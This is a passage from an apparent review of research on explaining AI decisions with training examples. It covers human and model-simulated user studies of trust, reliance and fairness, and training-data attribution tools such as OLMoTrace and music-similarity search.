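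None of these experiments showed people influential examples. Chen and colleagues mention influence functions as a way to choose examples, but used nearest neighbours because they were simpler. Trials with influential examples seem to be rare, and we can't assume the results for similar examples apply to influential ones, which don't have to resemble the input.

### Replacing the participants with models

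Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to ask whether language models could replace the participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, repeated versions of five earlier human studies with 14 models that can process text and images. They compared how the models and the people ranked the explanations by effect, not how large the effects were. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, averaged 0.65 across all models and studies.

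The argument for comparing ranks is that a language model's scores can all differ from people's and still put the explanations in the same order. Suppose people score 71% with examples and 61% without. If the model scores 15 points higher than people with examples and 20 points higher without, it gets 86% and 81%, so examples still rank first. If it instead scores 30 points higher without examples, it gets 91% and the order reverses. The ranking is therefore most reliable when people's scores differ widely between explanations.

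One of the five studies was Chen and colleagues' experiment with nearest neighbours. On the income task, all 14 models had a positive correlation with the human ranking, and the average was 0.67. But a positive correlation is easy to get with three conditions, because three of the six possible orders correlate positively with any given one. Only four models reproduced the human order exactly. Nine swapped two neighbouring conditions, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

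Some of those swaps may not matter. People had scored 61.1% alone and 60.6% with feature scores, a gap well within the margin of error, so the human order of these two is close to arbitrary. A swap between examples and working alone would be a real failure, but both swaps give a correlation of 0.5, so the correlation alone doesn't show which one occurred.

The profession task was less useful because the models already did so well without help that an explanation could add little. Kenny and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. The same problem generally arises when capable models stand in for people who find a task hard, who are often the people an explanation is supposed to help.

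In another of the five studies, participants learned how a person's blood alcohol depends on factors such as drinking, then predicted new cases without further explanations. Those who had seen how a case would need to change to get a different answer were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those given causal explanations and 59.0% for a control group. Because the models probably knew the formula for blood alcohol already, Kenny and colleagues gave them an invented rule with unnamed features instead. Eight of the 14 models put the three groups in the same order as the human results. This study didn't test explanations by training examples, so it doesn't show whether models can predict what people would learn from them.

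Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to shortlist explanation methods before testing them on people, but don't expect the models to replace user studies. That seems right for training examples in particular, because the effects found so far are mostly a few percentage points in either direction, and simulated rankings are least reliable when effects are that small.

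## Effects on trust, reliance and judgements of fairness

On the online platform QuickDraw, people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. For *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) showed training examples to 1,150 users. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, some users saw other people's drawings of the object they had meant to draw, some saw similar-looking drawings of different objects, and some saw both. Users who saw drawings of the intended object felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Seeing similar drawings of different objects did not always improve users' opinions.

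Cai and colleagues suggest that the lookalikes sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people. Suppose someone draws a teapot and the network fails to recognise it. If she sees that other people's teapots all have a clear spout and hers doesn't, she can blame her drawing. If she sees watering cans instead, she may wonder how the network could confuse the two. She learns more about the mistake from the watering cans, because they show what the network found similar and not just what it should have recognised. People thought more highly of the network when they saw examples of the intended object, but those examples probably explained less about its mistakes, so a higher opinion of a system that has just failed is weak evidence of understanding.

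The prediction experiments described earlier give little support for an assumption designers often make, that users who feel they understand a system can predict its behaviour. Microsoft's design guidance, for example, states that example-based explanations let users quickly understand a system's reasoning and therefore predict its behaviour. Feeling informed doesn't necessarily make people accept a system either. *Example and Feature importance-based Explanations for Black-box Machine Learning Models* (Adhikari, 2018) found that similar examples did better than feature scores or no explanation on transparency, confidence and whether people had enough information, but acceptance did not differ significantly between the three.

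### Liking an explanation and doing well with it

People often have only a weak preference between examples and other explanations. In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) asked ten therapists to rank three kinds of explanation by usefulness for getting to know a new system. Examples scored 36.7%, counterfactuals (descriptions of what would have changed the answer) 35.0% and feature scores 28.3%. If these percentages are shares of points, with three for first place, two for second and one for third, examples beat counterfactuals by 22 points to 21. For help with decisions, examples and feature scores tied.

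Chen and colleagues had each participant use both feature scores and similar examples, so they could compare preferences with performance. Eleven participants preferred feature scores, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature scores had made better decisions with examples. Preference was therefore a poor guide to what helped, but this doesn't show that people prefer what harms them, because most participants did better with examples.

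Effort may explain the gap. Some participants liked feature scores because highlighted words guided their attention and sped up their reading, whereas examples required them to compare several cases. Chen and colleagues relate this to work by Buçinca and colleagues on making people think harder about a model's advice, for example by slowing them down. These measures improved people's reliance on the model but made the experience less pleasant. Developers who choose explanations by user satisfaction may therefore pick the one that requires the least thought.

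### Trust in a system that is often wrong

In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson studied trust using a case-based system, so the case that users saw actually determined the answer. To predict whether someone leaving a pub was over the drink-driving limit, the system found the most similar of 85 recorded pub visits. The 89 participants who completed the study each judged 12 predictions. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

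Gates and colleagues compared four versions of an explanation. One showed only the most similar case. Two others also described, in a table or a short text, what that case had in common with the one being explained. The last version added a counterexample, the most similar person with the opposite result. Gates and colleagues expected the counterexample to help people see how far the first case applied, but it lowered the ratings. Where the difference from another version was significant, the average rating was about 0.25 to 0.4 points lower with the counterexample. About half the participants reported more trust with the single case than with the counterexample, and fewer than a quarter reported the reverse. Neither the table nor the text was significantly better than the single case.

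A counterexample ought to make people less certain, because it can show that the system's answer depends on a small difference, which they couldn't see from a single case. For example, a woman who drank four units may be over the limit while a very similar woman who drank three and a half is under it.

The system's accuracy in this experiment also didn't justify much trust. Gates and colleagues chose the 12 cases so that about half the predictions were wrong, no better than chance, and they didn't tell participants which ones. Average trust was still above the middle of the scale with every version. The lower ratings with a counterexample were therefore closer to what the system's accuracy justified, although participants had no feedback from which to judge that accuracy.

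Whether a prediction was right significantly affected all three ratings. Gates and colleagues say the results suggest that wrong predictions received lower ratings, but they don't draw a firm conclusion. Similarity between the two cases also affected how convincing people found the explanation and how much they trusted the system. People who know something about alcohol may have noticed some errors without the explanation.

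The study doesn't report whether the counterexample lowered trust more for wrong predictions than for right ones, which would be more useful to know. According to Gates and colleagues, Doyle and colleagues found in 2006 that counterexamples had little effect overall but were useful when people thought a recommendation was incorrect. Counterexamples should help in those cases, but an average over all predictions can hide the benefit.

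Average trust is not enough to tell whether an explanation works. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without an explanation, people accept 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Two explanations each reduce the overall acceptance rate to 75%.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
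| Explanation that makes people doubt everything | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 65 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 72 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 89 |

Both explanations lower trust by the same amount, but one makes decisions worse and the other makes them much better. To tell them apart, researchers have to record what people decide when the model is right and when it is wrong.

### Relying on the model when it is right

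Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) describe the evidence on how explanation styles affect reliance as mixed. Chen and colleagues provide some of the more detailed evidence, because their participants judged every case on their own before seeing the model's answer. The following results combine the counts from both of their tasks.

| Model's answer | Person's first answer | Right in the end with feature scores | Right in the end with examples |
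|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

When the model was right, people were right 88% of the time with either kind of explanation. When it was wrong, feature scores lowered people's accuracy from 40% on their own to 21%, while examples lowered it only from 49% to 44%. This is better evidence for examples than the overall accuracy figures, because it shows that people became more selective and not just more sceptical. Even with examples, though, they were wrong about more than half of the cases that the model got wrong.

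Chen and colleagues explain the difference through intuition, meaning the beliefs and rules of thumb people bring to a decision. Participants overruled the model when they had a strong opinion, when the explanation conflicted with what they knew about the features, or when they saw signs that the model was unreliable. Feature scores tended to weaken people's own opinions. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less". In eight cases, people who had judged an income correctly switched to the model's wrong answer after seeing feature scores, and in five of these they admitted having little sense of the right answer.

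Examples left more room for independent judgement, because people could read the case first and the examples afterwards. They also conflicted less with people's ways of thinking. Most people can say whether two workers have similar jobs, but few know exactly how much age should count towards an income prediction, and some participants rejected correct answers because they disagreed with the size of one score.

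Chen and colleagues expect people who know little about a subject to benefit most from seeing where a model has failed on similar cases, because they have fewer grounds for overruling it. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples, but this is weak support because people selected for a low first score tend to do better the second time anyway.

How the examples are chosen may matter more than whether an explanation uses examples. Chen and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Wang and Yin, in which examples were worse than feature scores at supporting appropriate reliance. Wang and Yin showed only training examples that the model had classified correctly, one with the same predicted class as the input and one with a different class. Their participants therefore never saw the clearest warning in Chen and colleagues' experiment, a wrong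 prediction on a similar case. The tasks also differed, so the choice of examples may not explain the conflicting results.

The choice of task can also make a study's results misleading. Asking people to predict a model's answer is a proxy for the work that the explanation should help with. It forces them to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and copy the model's answer. An explanation may therefore help people in a prediction test but have little effect in use. Thinking aloud creates a milder version of this problem, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have paid more attention to the explanations than people normally would.

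### Exploring similar patients before deciding

Lee and colleagues came closer to real use by testing 16 therapists on a task they do at work. The therapists watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking, and judged how well the patients moved. A neural network trained on videos of 15 patients provided another assessment, with a chart of the three most important features of the movement.

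In one condition, the therapists could also explore an interactive map of the five most similar training cases, which showed each patient's condition, how well the model had done on the case and how much human therapists had agreed on it. The aim was to show them the model's strengths and weaknesses before they relied on it. In each condition, they assessed eight videos alone and then with the model, which was wrong on four of the eight. The table gives their F1 scores out of 100, where higher is better.

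| Model's answer | Features only: alone, then with the model | Features and examples: alone, then with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 84, then 88 | 87, then 88 |
| Wrong | 79, then 68 | 86, then 79 |
| All cases | 81, then 78 | 86, then 84 |

Wrong answers from the model lowered the therapists' scores by 7 points with examples and 11 without. Lee and colleagues interpret this as better reliance. However, they report no test of the difference between the two drops, and the therapists had already scored higher in the condition with examples before seeing the model's output. Right answers raised their scores by 1 point in that condition and 4 in the other, partly because they had less room to improve with examples.

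The benefit was much smaller when measured by the share of correct decisions, which was 89.6% with examples and 88.9% without. The paper's text gives the difference as 2.7 points, but these figures differ by 0.7, or about one decision across 16 therapists with eight cases each. Therapists did work faster with examples, taking 45 seconds per assessment instead of 60.

Even a clear benefit wouldn't have shown that seeing similar patients helped, because the therapists also saw the model's record on those patients and the level of agreement among human experts, and either might have produced the benefit. The study does show how much a model's errors can harm professionals' performance. In both conditions, the therapists did slightly worse with the model than alone, though they would presumably have done better if the model had been wrong as rarely as it is in normal use.

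### Why people rate similar cases as unfair

People who receive a decision, rather than make it, want to know whether it treats them fairly, and a similar case can be a poor explanation. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) wrote fictional cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, among other things. In one, Sarah is told that she doesn't qualify for the cheapest premium, and the explanation describes Claire, a past customer of similar age and driving habits who had an accident the following year.

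Other versions explained the decision by giving the influence of each factor, statistics for people in the same demographic groups, or what Sarah would have to change to get a different result. The researchers interviewed 19 people in a laboratory and then ran two online studies. In one, 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none. In the other, 65 people compared all four styles on the same case.

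According to results that Dodge quotes, showing people similar cases made them rate the process as less fair and the factors as less appropriate, most consistently in comparison with explanations of what would have to change to get a different decision. The effect appeared mainly when people compared several styles of explanation. Binns and colleagues report that when people saw only one style, differences between the scenarios hid any effect of the explanation. Customers normally receive only one explanation, so the finding may matter less in practice than a ranking of the four styles suggests.

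The interviews help to explain the low ratings. One participant objected that one employee's bad performance didn't mean that a similar employee would also perform badly. Another wanted to know how many previous customers a decision was based on. People also approved of explanations that told the applicant what to do, such as borrowing less, but hearing about Claire's accident doesn't tell Sarah what to do. These are reasonable objections to justifying a decision with a single case. They don't show whether people judged a model correctly, because the decisions were fictional and there was no model.

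*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) did use a model, the predictor of reoffending mentioned earlier, which was right about 67% of the time. More than 160 online workers judged its fairness using the same four styles of explanation. Participants again rated the case-based version, which gave the number of people with identical records, as the least fair.

Some participants said the explanation gave little information about how the model reached its answer. Others found the numbers too small to justify the decision. One participant objected that there were only 22 identical people and that only a little over half of them had reoffended.

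That objection is sound. Suppose 12 of the 22 had reoffended, or 55%. With so few people, the 95% margin of error runs from about 34% to 75%, so these cases alone can't show whether such a defendant is more likely than not to reoffend. The model also learned from other defendants, so its evidence is somewhat stronger, but a model that is wrong a third of the time should worry people. The low rating looks like a correct reading of weak evidence. A list of feature weights would have hidden the weakness, and people would perhaps have rated it higher. A low rating also looks correct when most of the identical people had the opposite outcome to the one predicted, as sometimes happened with this model.

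Low ratings don't show that people found the right problem. The model had a known racial bias, and Dodge and colleagues compared it with a version trained on data they had processed to reduce it. In the original data, they found 23 defendants for whom changing only the recorded race changed the prediction. All were close to the decision boundary, so the researchers expected the case-based explanation to reveal these cases by showing low percentages.

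A percentage near 50% suggests that a decision was close, but it can't show that race changed the prediction, because everyone in the comparison is identical to the defendant on every feature, including race. An explanation of which changes would alter the prediction can show that a different race would have done so. A person who sees only the cases may rightly distrust the decision without discovering why it is unfair. Dodge and colleagues conclude that different styles of explanation may be better at exposing different problems, such as bias throughout a model or unfair treatment of one person.

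### Describing the whole dataset to users

Bias throughout a model is hard to see in a few similar cases, but a description of the entire dataset may reveal one cause of it. Jin and colleagues count information about the dataset as a form of explanation alongside examples. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) developed such descriptions from datasheets, the standard documents that dataset creators write for developers. Their descriptions cover how the data were collected and labelled, whom the data represent, what uses they suit and what problems they have. These are global explanations of the data and don't describe how the model uses them.

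In the main study, 27 people with varying knowledge of machine learning read descriptions for four imaginary systems. The data for university admissions and speaker recognition were fairly balanced. The data for bail decisions and for recognising facial expressions had obvious warning signs, such as small samples, uneven representation of groups and previously reported problems.

| Median rating | Balanced data | Data with warning signs |
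|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6 to 42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1 to 7) | 5 | 4 |
| Explanation gave an idea of the data (1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |

People rated the explanation as equally informative whether it reflected well or badly on the system, but their trust in the system changed. An honest explanation should ideally have this effect, so a drop in trust shouldn't count against the explanation. Ratings did not differ significantly between experts and beginners, although some experts had worried that beginners wouldn't understand the descriptions.

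However, the comparison has a serious weakness because the warning signs always appeared with the same two systems. People may have trusted those systems less because of what they were for. Many people would be uneasy about a computer that recommends bail decisions even if its training data were perfect. Anik and Bunt also did not include a group that saw no explanations, and they measured opinions about imaginary systems rather than decisions about real ones.

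The interviews suggest that most people paid attention to the content of the descriptions. Of the 27 people interviewed, 22 said this content had affected their trust, and 18 named the demographic information as the most influential part. The other five said they trusted the system more simply because it came with an explanation, which showed that the organisation was being open. That reaction is risky, since an organisation could gain the same trust by publishing a description of poor data that few people read closely.

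People can also lose trust for a bad reason. One participant had assumed that a clever algorithm prepared the data and was disappointed to learn that workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had done it. Human labelling is common and can be more accurate than automatic labelling, so its use alone is weak evidence about the quality of the system.

Most participants said the descriptions helped them judge fairness, but six found them insufficient, and three of those, all experts, wanted to know which factors affected the system's decisions. Those factors matter because a model trained on balanced data can still use a person's race or gender unfairly, and a developer can reduce a bias in the data, as Dodge and colleagues did. Users can therefore learn from a description of the data where to look for unfairness, but they need evidence about the model's decisions to know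 whether it is there.

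## Showing training data to users and developers of generative models

A description of a whole dataset doesn't show where a particular sentence in a chatbot's answer came from. Finding the source is difficult because generative models have enormous training sets, and a long answer, a picture or a song can draw on many examples at once. Estimating how much each example influenced an output takes a great deal of computation, so tools for ordinary users tend to look for training data that resemble the output.

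### Matching an answer against the training text

*OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares the answers of Ai2's OLMo models with all of their training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Most of this text comes from the first and longest stage of training, but it also includes the 1.7 million examples from the last stage, which turned the model into an assistant.

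OLMoTrace runs after the model has finished its answer and finds the stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't start or end in the middle of a word or continue past the end of a sentence or line, and the tool ignores any match that lies inside a longer one.

Many of these matches are stock phrases, so the tool keeps only the least common ones. It estimates how common a stretch is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. Four words that each make up 1 in 100 tokens give 10⁻⁸, while two words that each make up 1 in a million give 10⁻¹², so the tool ranks the two-word stretch as more unusual even though it is shorter. The tool keeps a number of stretches equal to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.

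For each remaining stretch, the tool fetches up to ten documents that contain it, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping stretches and passages from the same document. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search score based on the words a document shares with the question and answer, with more weight for rare words. The user sees the matching words highlighted in the answer and the documents in a panel beside it, with stronger colours for higher scores.

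Nobody could scan 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer, so Liu and colleagues built an index in advance. It lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. Suppose the entire training text were "the cat sat on the mat" and the answer were "the cat ran". The index would have these six entries:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
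6. the mat

"The cat ran" belongs between entries 4 and 5. The longest match that starts at its first word must be with one of those two neighbours, and here it is "the cat", from entry 5. Each starting point in the answer therefore needs only one lookup, and a computer can run these lookups at the same time. On 98 real conversations, whose answers averaged 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. This speed requires an index that takes up 40 terabytes of disk.

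### How relevant the documents are

An expert rated the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations on a scale from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). Liu and colleagues then had the language model GPT-4o do the same and used its ratings to improve the tool. The table counts a document as relevant if it scored 2 or 3.

| Version and judge | Average score, first document | Average score, top five | Relevant, first document | Relevant, top five |
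|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 | 63.0% | 46.2% |
| Early version, GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 | 62.2% | 47.0% |
| Final version, GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 | 63.3% | 55.1% |

Even in the final version, more than a third of the first documents and nearly half of the top five were too general or on the wrong topic. This is unsurprising, because an unusual phrase can appear in documents on any subject. Preferring rare stretches of text to long ones raised the share of relevant first documents from 57.1% to 64.3% when Liu and colleagues changed nothing else.

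GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with the expert's (rank correlation 0.73). But the researchers appear to have tuned the tool on the same conversations they used to evaluate it, so it may do somewhat worse on others. Also, no person rated the final version.

These ratings all concern a document's topic, not its effect on the answer. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to take the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. But they also justify the method by the rule of thumb that training text which overlaps with an output is likely to have influenced it. The earlier work on tracing facts gives a reason to doubt that rule, because the texts that stated a fact often contributed less to the model's learning it than other texts did.

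In one of the OLMoTrace paper's examples, OLMo solved a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. One step of its solution was that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. OLMoTrace found the same calculation, word for word, in the last stage of the training data. The model may have memorised that line, but a model that had learned to do the calculation would write it too, because 210 is the right answer and there are only a few usual ways to set out the working. The match therefore doesn't show whether the model memorised the line or worked it out.

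Matches are better evidence about originality. When OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story, the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The match shows a reader that the phrase isn't new, whether or not the model took it from that document.

Readers can conclude much less from the absence of a match, because a document that states the same idea in other words or another language won't appear, however much the model learned from it.

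How useful a match is for checking facts depends on its source. When OLMo said that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool showed documents containing those words. For most documents from the first stage of training, the user can find the address of the original web page and judge whether it is reliable. A match alone shows only that somebody wrote the same thing before, and a popular myth would match many documents.

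### Documents fetched before and after an answer

OLMoTrace looks much like a chatbot that lists its sources, but it finds training documents after the model has written its answer. These documents are a post-hoc explanation and can't change the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first searches a collection of documents, which needn't come from the training data, and gives the results to the language model as input, so they can change what it writes.

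Even in a RAG system, a listed source may not support the sentence next to it, since the model can misread or ignore the document. Some products also search for support after the answer is written. Liu and colleagues describe how Google's Gemini app can highlight parts of an answer and show similar search results, which come from the current web and not from Gemini's training data. All three displays put a document beside a sentence, so users are unlikely to tell them apart unless the interface explains which one it is showing.

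Sources can help people tell better answers from worse ones if they come with an honest account of the answer's weaknesses. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 online workers compared pairs of answers to the same question, one of them deliberately made worse. They said which answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing explanations. Depending on the question, the explanations listed sources, linked each statement to a source, or described what the answer left out. The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

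The explanations made this fairly easy by labeling answers that came from the model's memory alone as having "no traceable origin" or lacking verifiable references. The result shows that people listen to an accurate warning, but a chatbot that attaches plausible but irrelevant sources to a bad answer gives no such warning. Of the 300 comparisons, 180 came from just the six workers who finished every task. The study also measured only which answer people trusted and did not track whether they used it.

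Some participants didn't care about sources when the question was a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. Others preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

### Finding the songs behind generated music

Musicians have a more personal interest in where an output came from, since a generated song may imitate somebody's work. In *Exploring Musical Roots*, Barnett, García and Pardo (2024) compared generated music with more than five million song clips. They used representations (embeddings) from a separate audio network and counted a clip as approximately memorised if the similarity was above a set threshold.

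The researchers also asked people to compare songs, to check that their measure agreed with human hearing. This is sensible, because a listener who can't hear the resemblance will get nothing from the result, but it doesn't test whether training clips influenced the output. *Subjective Listening Evaluation Examples*, a web page with recordings from the project, says that output very similar to a training clip was "presumably" influenced by it.

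That presumption is weaker here than for the similar examples described earlier, because the representation comes from outside the model. A measure of this kind necessarily fails Hanawa and colleagues' test with random parameters. If two music models produced the same clip, the list of similar songs would be the same for both, even if one had never trained on any of those songs. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025) makes the related criticism that such methods depend entirely on how the outside network represents music. Their practical advantage is that they work without access to the model's internals.

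Whether users need to know which training examples influenced an output, or only which ones resemble it, depends on their purpose. A songwriter worried about releasing something too close to an existing song needs to know about the resemblance, and its cause is secondary. The cause matters more for royalties. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes paying for the training music that causally influenced an output, and argues that perceived similarity may identify the most influential songs but misses the broader contribution of the data. If attribution decay also occurs in music models, there may often be no single song to pay for.

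*Lay Stakeholder Centric Sociotechnical Mechanisms For Addressing the Impacts of Generative AI* (Barnett, 2025) is a plan for further research, mainly about what users know. Barnett argues that people who generate music risk infringing copyright or appropriating another culture's music partly because they don't know what their "new" song resembles. Barnett plans to build an interface on the earlier method and test how much better informed it makes musicians and non-musicians about what they create.

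In such a test, "better informed" could mean, for example, that users learned about music or that they learned about the model. Suppose a user generates a funk track, and the interface shows her a similar song by a band she hadn't heard of. She is delighted, looks up the band and credits them when she publishes. She has learned about music and may well have behaved better as a result. But if the interface had searched songs the model never trained on, it would also have found something similar, and she would probably have been just as pleased. Her enthusiasm therefore doesn't show that she learned anything true about the model. To test whether users do, researchers could secretly include songs from outside the training set and see whether users' conclusions change. They would also have to record what people do with the tool once the novelty has worn off.

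### What developers want from training examples

Most people who use a model have little reason to look at its training data. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in areas such as health, recruitment and autonomous vehicles. Four used these systems and six developed them. The users mostly found training data uninteresting or had no time for it, and they struggled most with knowing how far to trust the system. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only four users and three of them worked with chatbots, but it fits the common-sense view that people want to get on with their jobs.

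Developers were much more interested, because they can change the data. They often use a standard model with standard settings and spend most of their effort on the dataset. So when a model goes wrong, they suspect missing entries, wrong labels, outdated records or a mismatch between the training data and the cases the model now handles. None of the ten had heard of training data attribution, even though finding such faults is one of its main uses. One developer expected it to save time by pointing to faulty data.

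Nguyen and colleagues then surveyed 31 developers, using two imaginary jobs: fixing an app that identifies birds and fixing one that scores applicants for credit. In each, participants saw one mistake by a real model and adjusted a tool until it showed the training data they found most useful for understanding the mistake. They had three choices to make:

- **The change to the data.** The tool could rank examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them ten times as much weight.
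- **The measure of the effect.** This could be the change in the loss, in the probability of the correct class or in the probability of the class that the model predicted.
- **The number of examples.** The tool could show anything from one to ten.

Most attribution research corresponds to only one of the 90 settings, how removing a single example changes the loss. The developers showed no significant preference for removal or for the loss. Their choices depended on what they thought had gone wrong. Someone who suspects a wrong label would want to know what happens if the label changes, while someone who suspects that the model saw too few birds of one species would care more about the effect of giving those examples extra weight.

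The lack of a significant preference is weak evidence that developers have none. If we count each person once, and suppose that 15 of the 31 chose removal and 8 chose each of the other two, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.2. The test would therefore miss a preference shared by nearly half the group. It is safer to conclude that neither removal nor the loss is overwhelmingly popular.

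Developers had a significant preference for seeing ten examples. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a need for group attribution, but ten was the maximum, and a longer list takes the reader little extra effort.

A list of ten separately scored examples is also different from one score for all ten. In the earlier vote among photos, each cat photo would score zero on its own, and only a group score would show their combined effect. The survey shows that developers want to see more than one example, but it doesn't show which of these two displays would help them.

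Developers also wanted explanations to be reliable and stable. Because training is partly random, an attribution method may point to different examples for the same mistake after the model is retrained on the same data. This would frustrate a developer who had already spent hours correcting the first set.

The survey asked what developers found useful but didn't time them or check whether they fixed anything, so it can't show that attribution speeds up debugging. The test of TracIn described earlier gives a rough idea of how much checking it could save. A developer who checked the 10,000 top-ranked images would find over 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels, compared with about 1,000 if they checked the same number in random order. But those errors were planted, and the figure holds only if the developer recognises every wrong label on sight. A fair trial would give developers the same faulty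 model, compare attribution with something simpler, such as a list of the training examples that the model fits worst, and measure how long they took and how much the corrected model improved.

### Who can see the training data

Any company could offer a tool like OLMoTrace for its own models, since the method requires only the full training data and an index. Ai2 can offer OLMoTrace to everyone because it publishes its training data. Many other developers keep theirs secret. They could still show users selected matches, but outsiders could not check whether the search covered all the training data or whether the company had left out embarrassing documents.

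People outside the companies have to rely on public datasets. CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* (2026) reports that musicians have been finding their own songs with a search tool from The Atlantic that covers several public training datasets. A hit shows that a song was in a dataset, but not that a particular company trained on that dataset, let alone that the song affected a particular output.

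Showing training data to users can cause harm. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace could make copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material easier to find. The tool first displays 80 tokens around each match and then, on request, up to 500, which is several paragraphs. Linking to the original page would reproduce less text, but links break, and private records have no public page.

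Some training examples can be shown to developers but not to users. A hospital's developers may be allowed to read the patient records behind a mistaken diagnosis, even if the patient who received the diagnosis is not. Scores for groups of examples, such as the influence of a whole topic, reveal less about individuals, but the patient has to trust the hospital's description of what the group contains.

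Withholding examples can also distort the explanation. If the three most influential of ten records are private, showing only the other seven makes weaker influences look like the main ones. A system can reduce this problem by stating how many examples it withheld and where they ranked, although for a very small group even that might help someone guess whose records they are.
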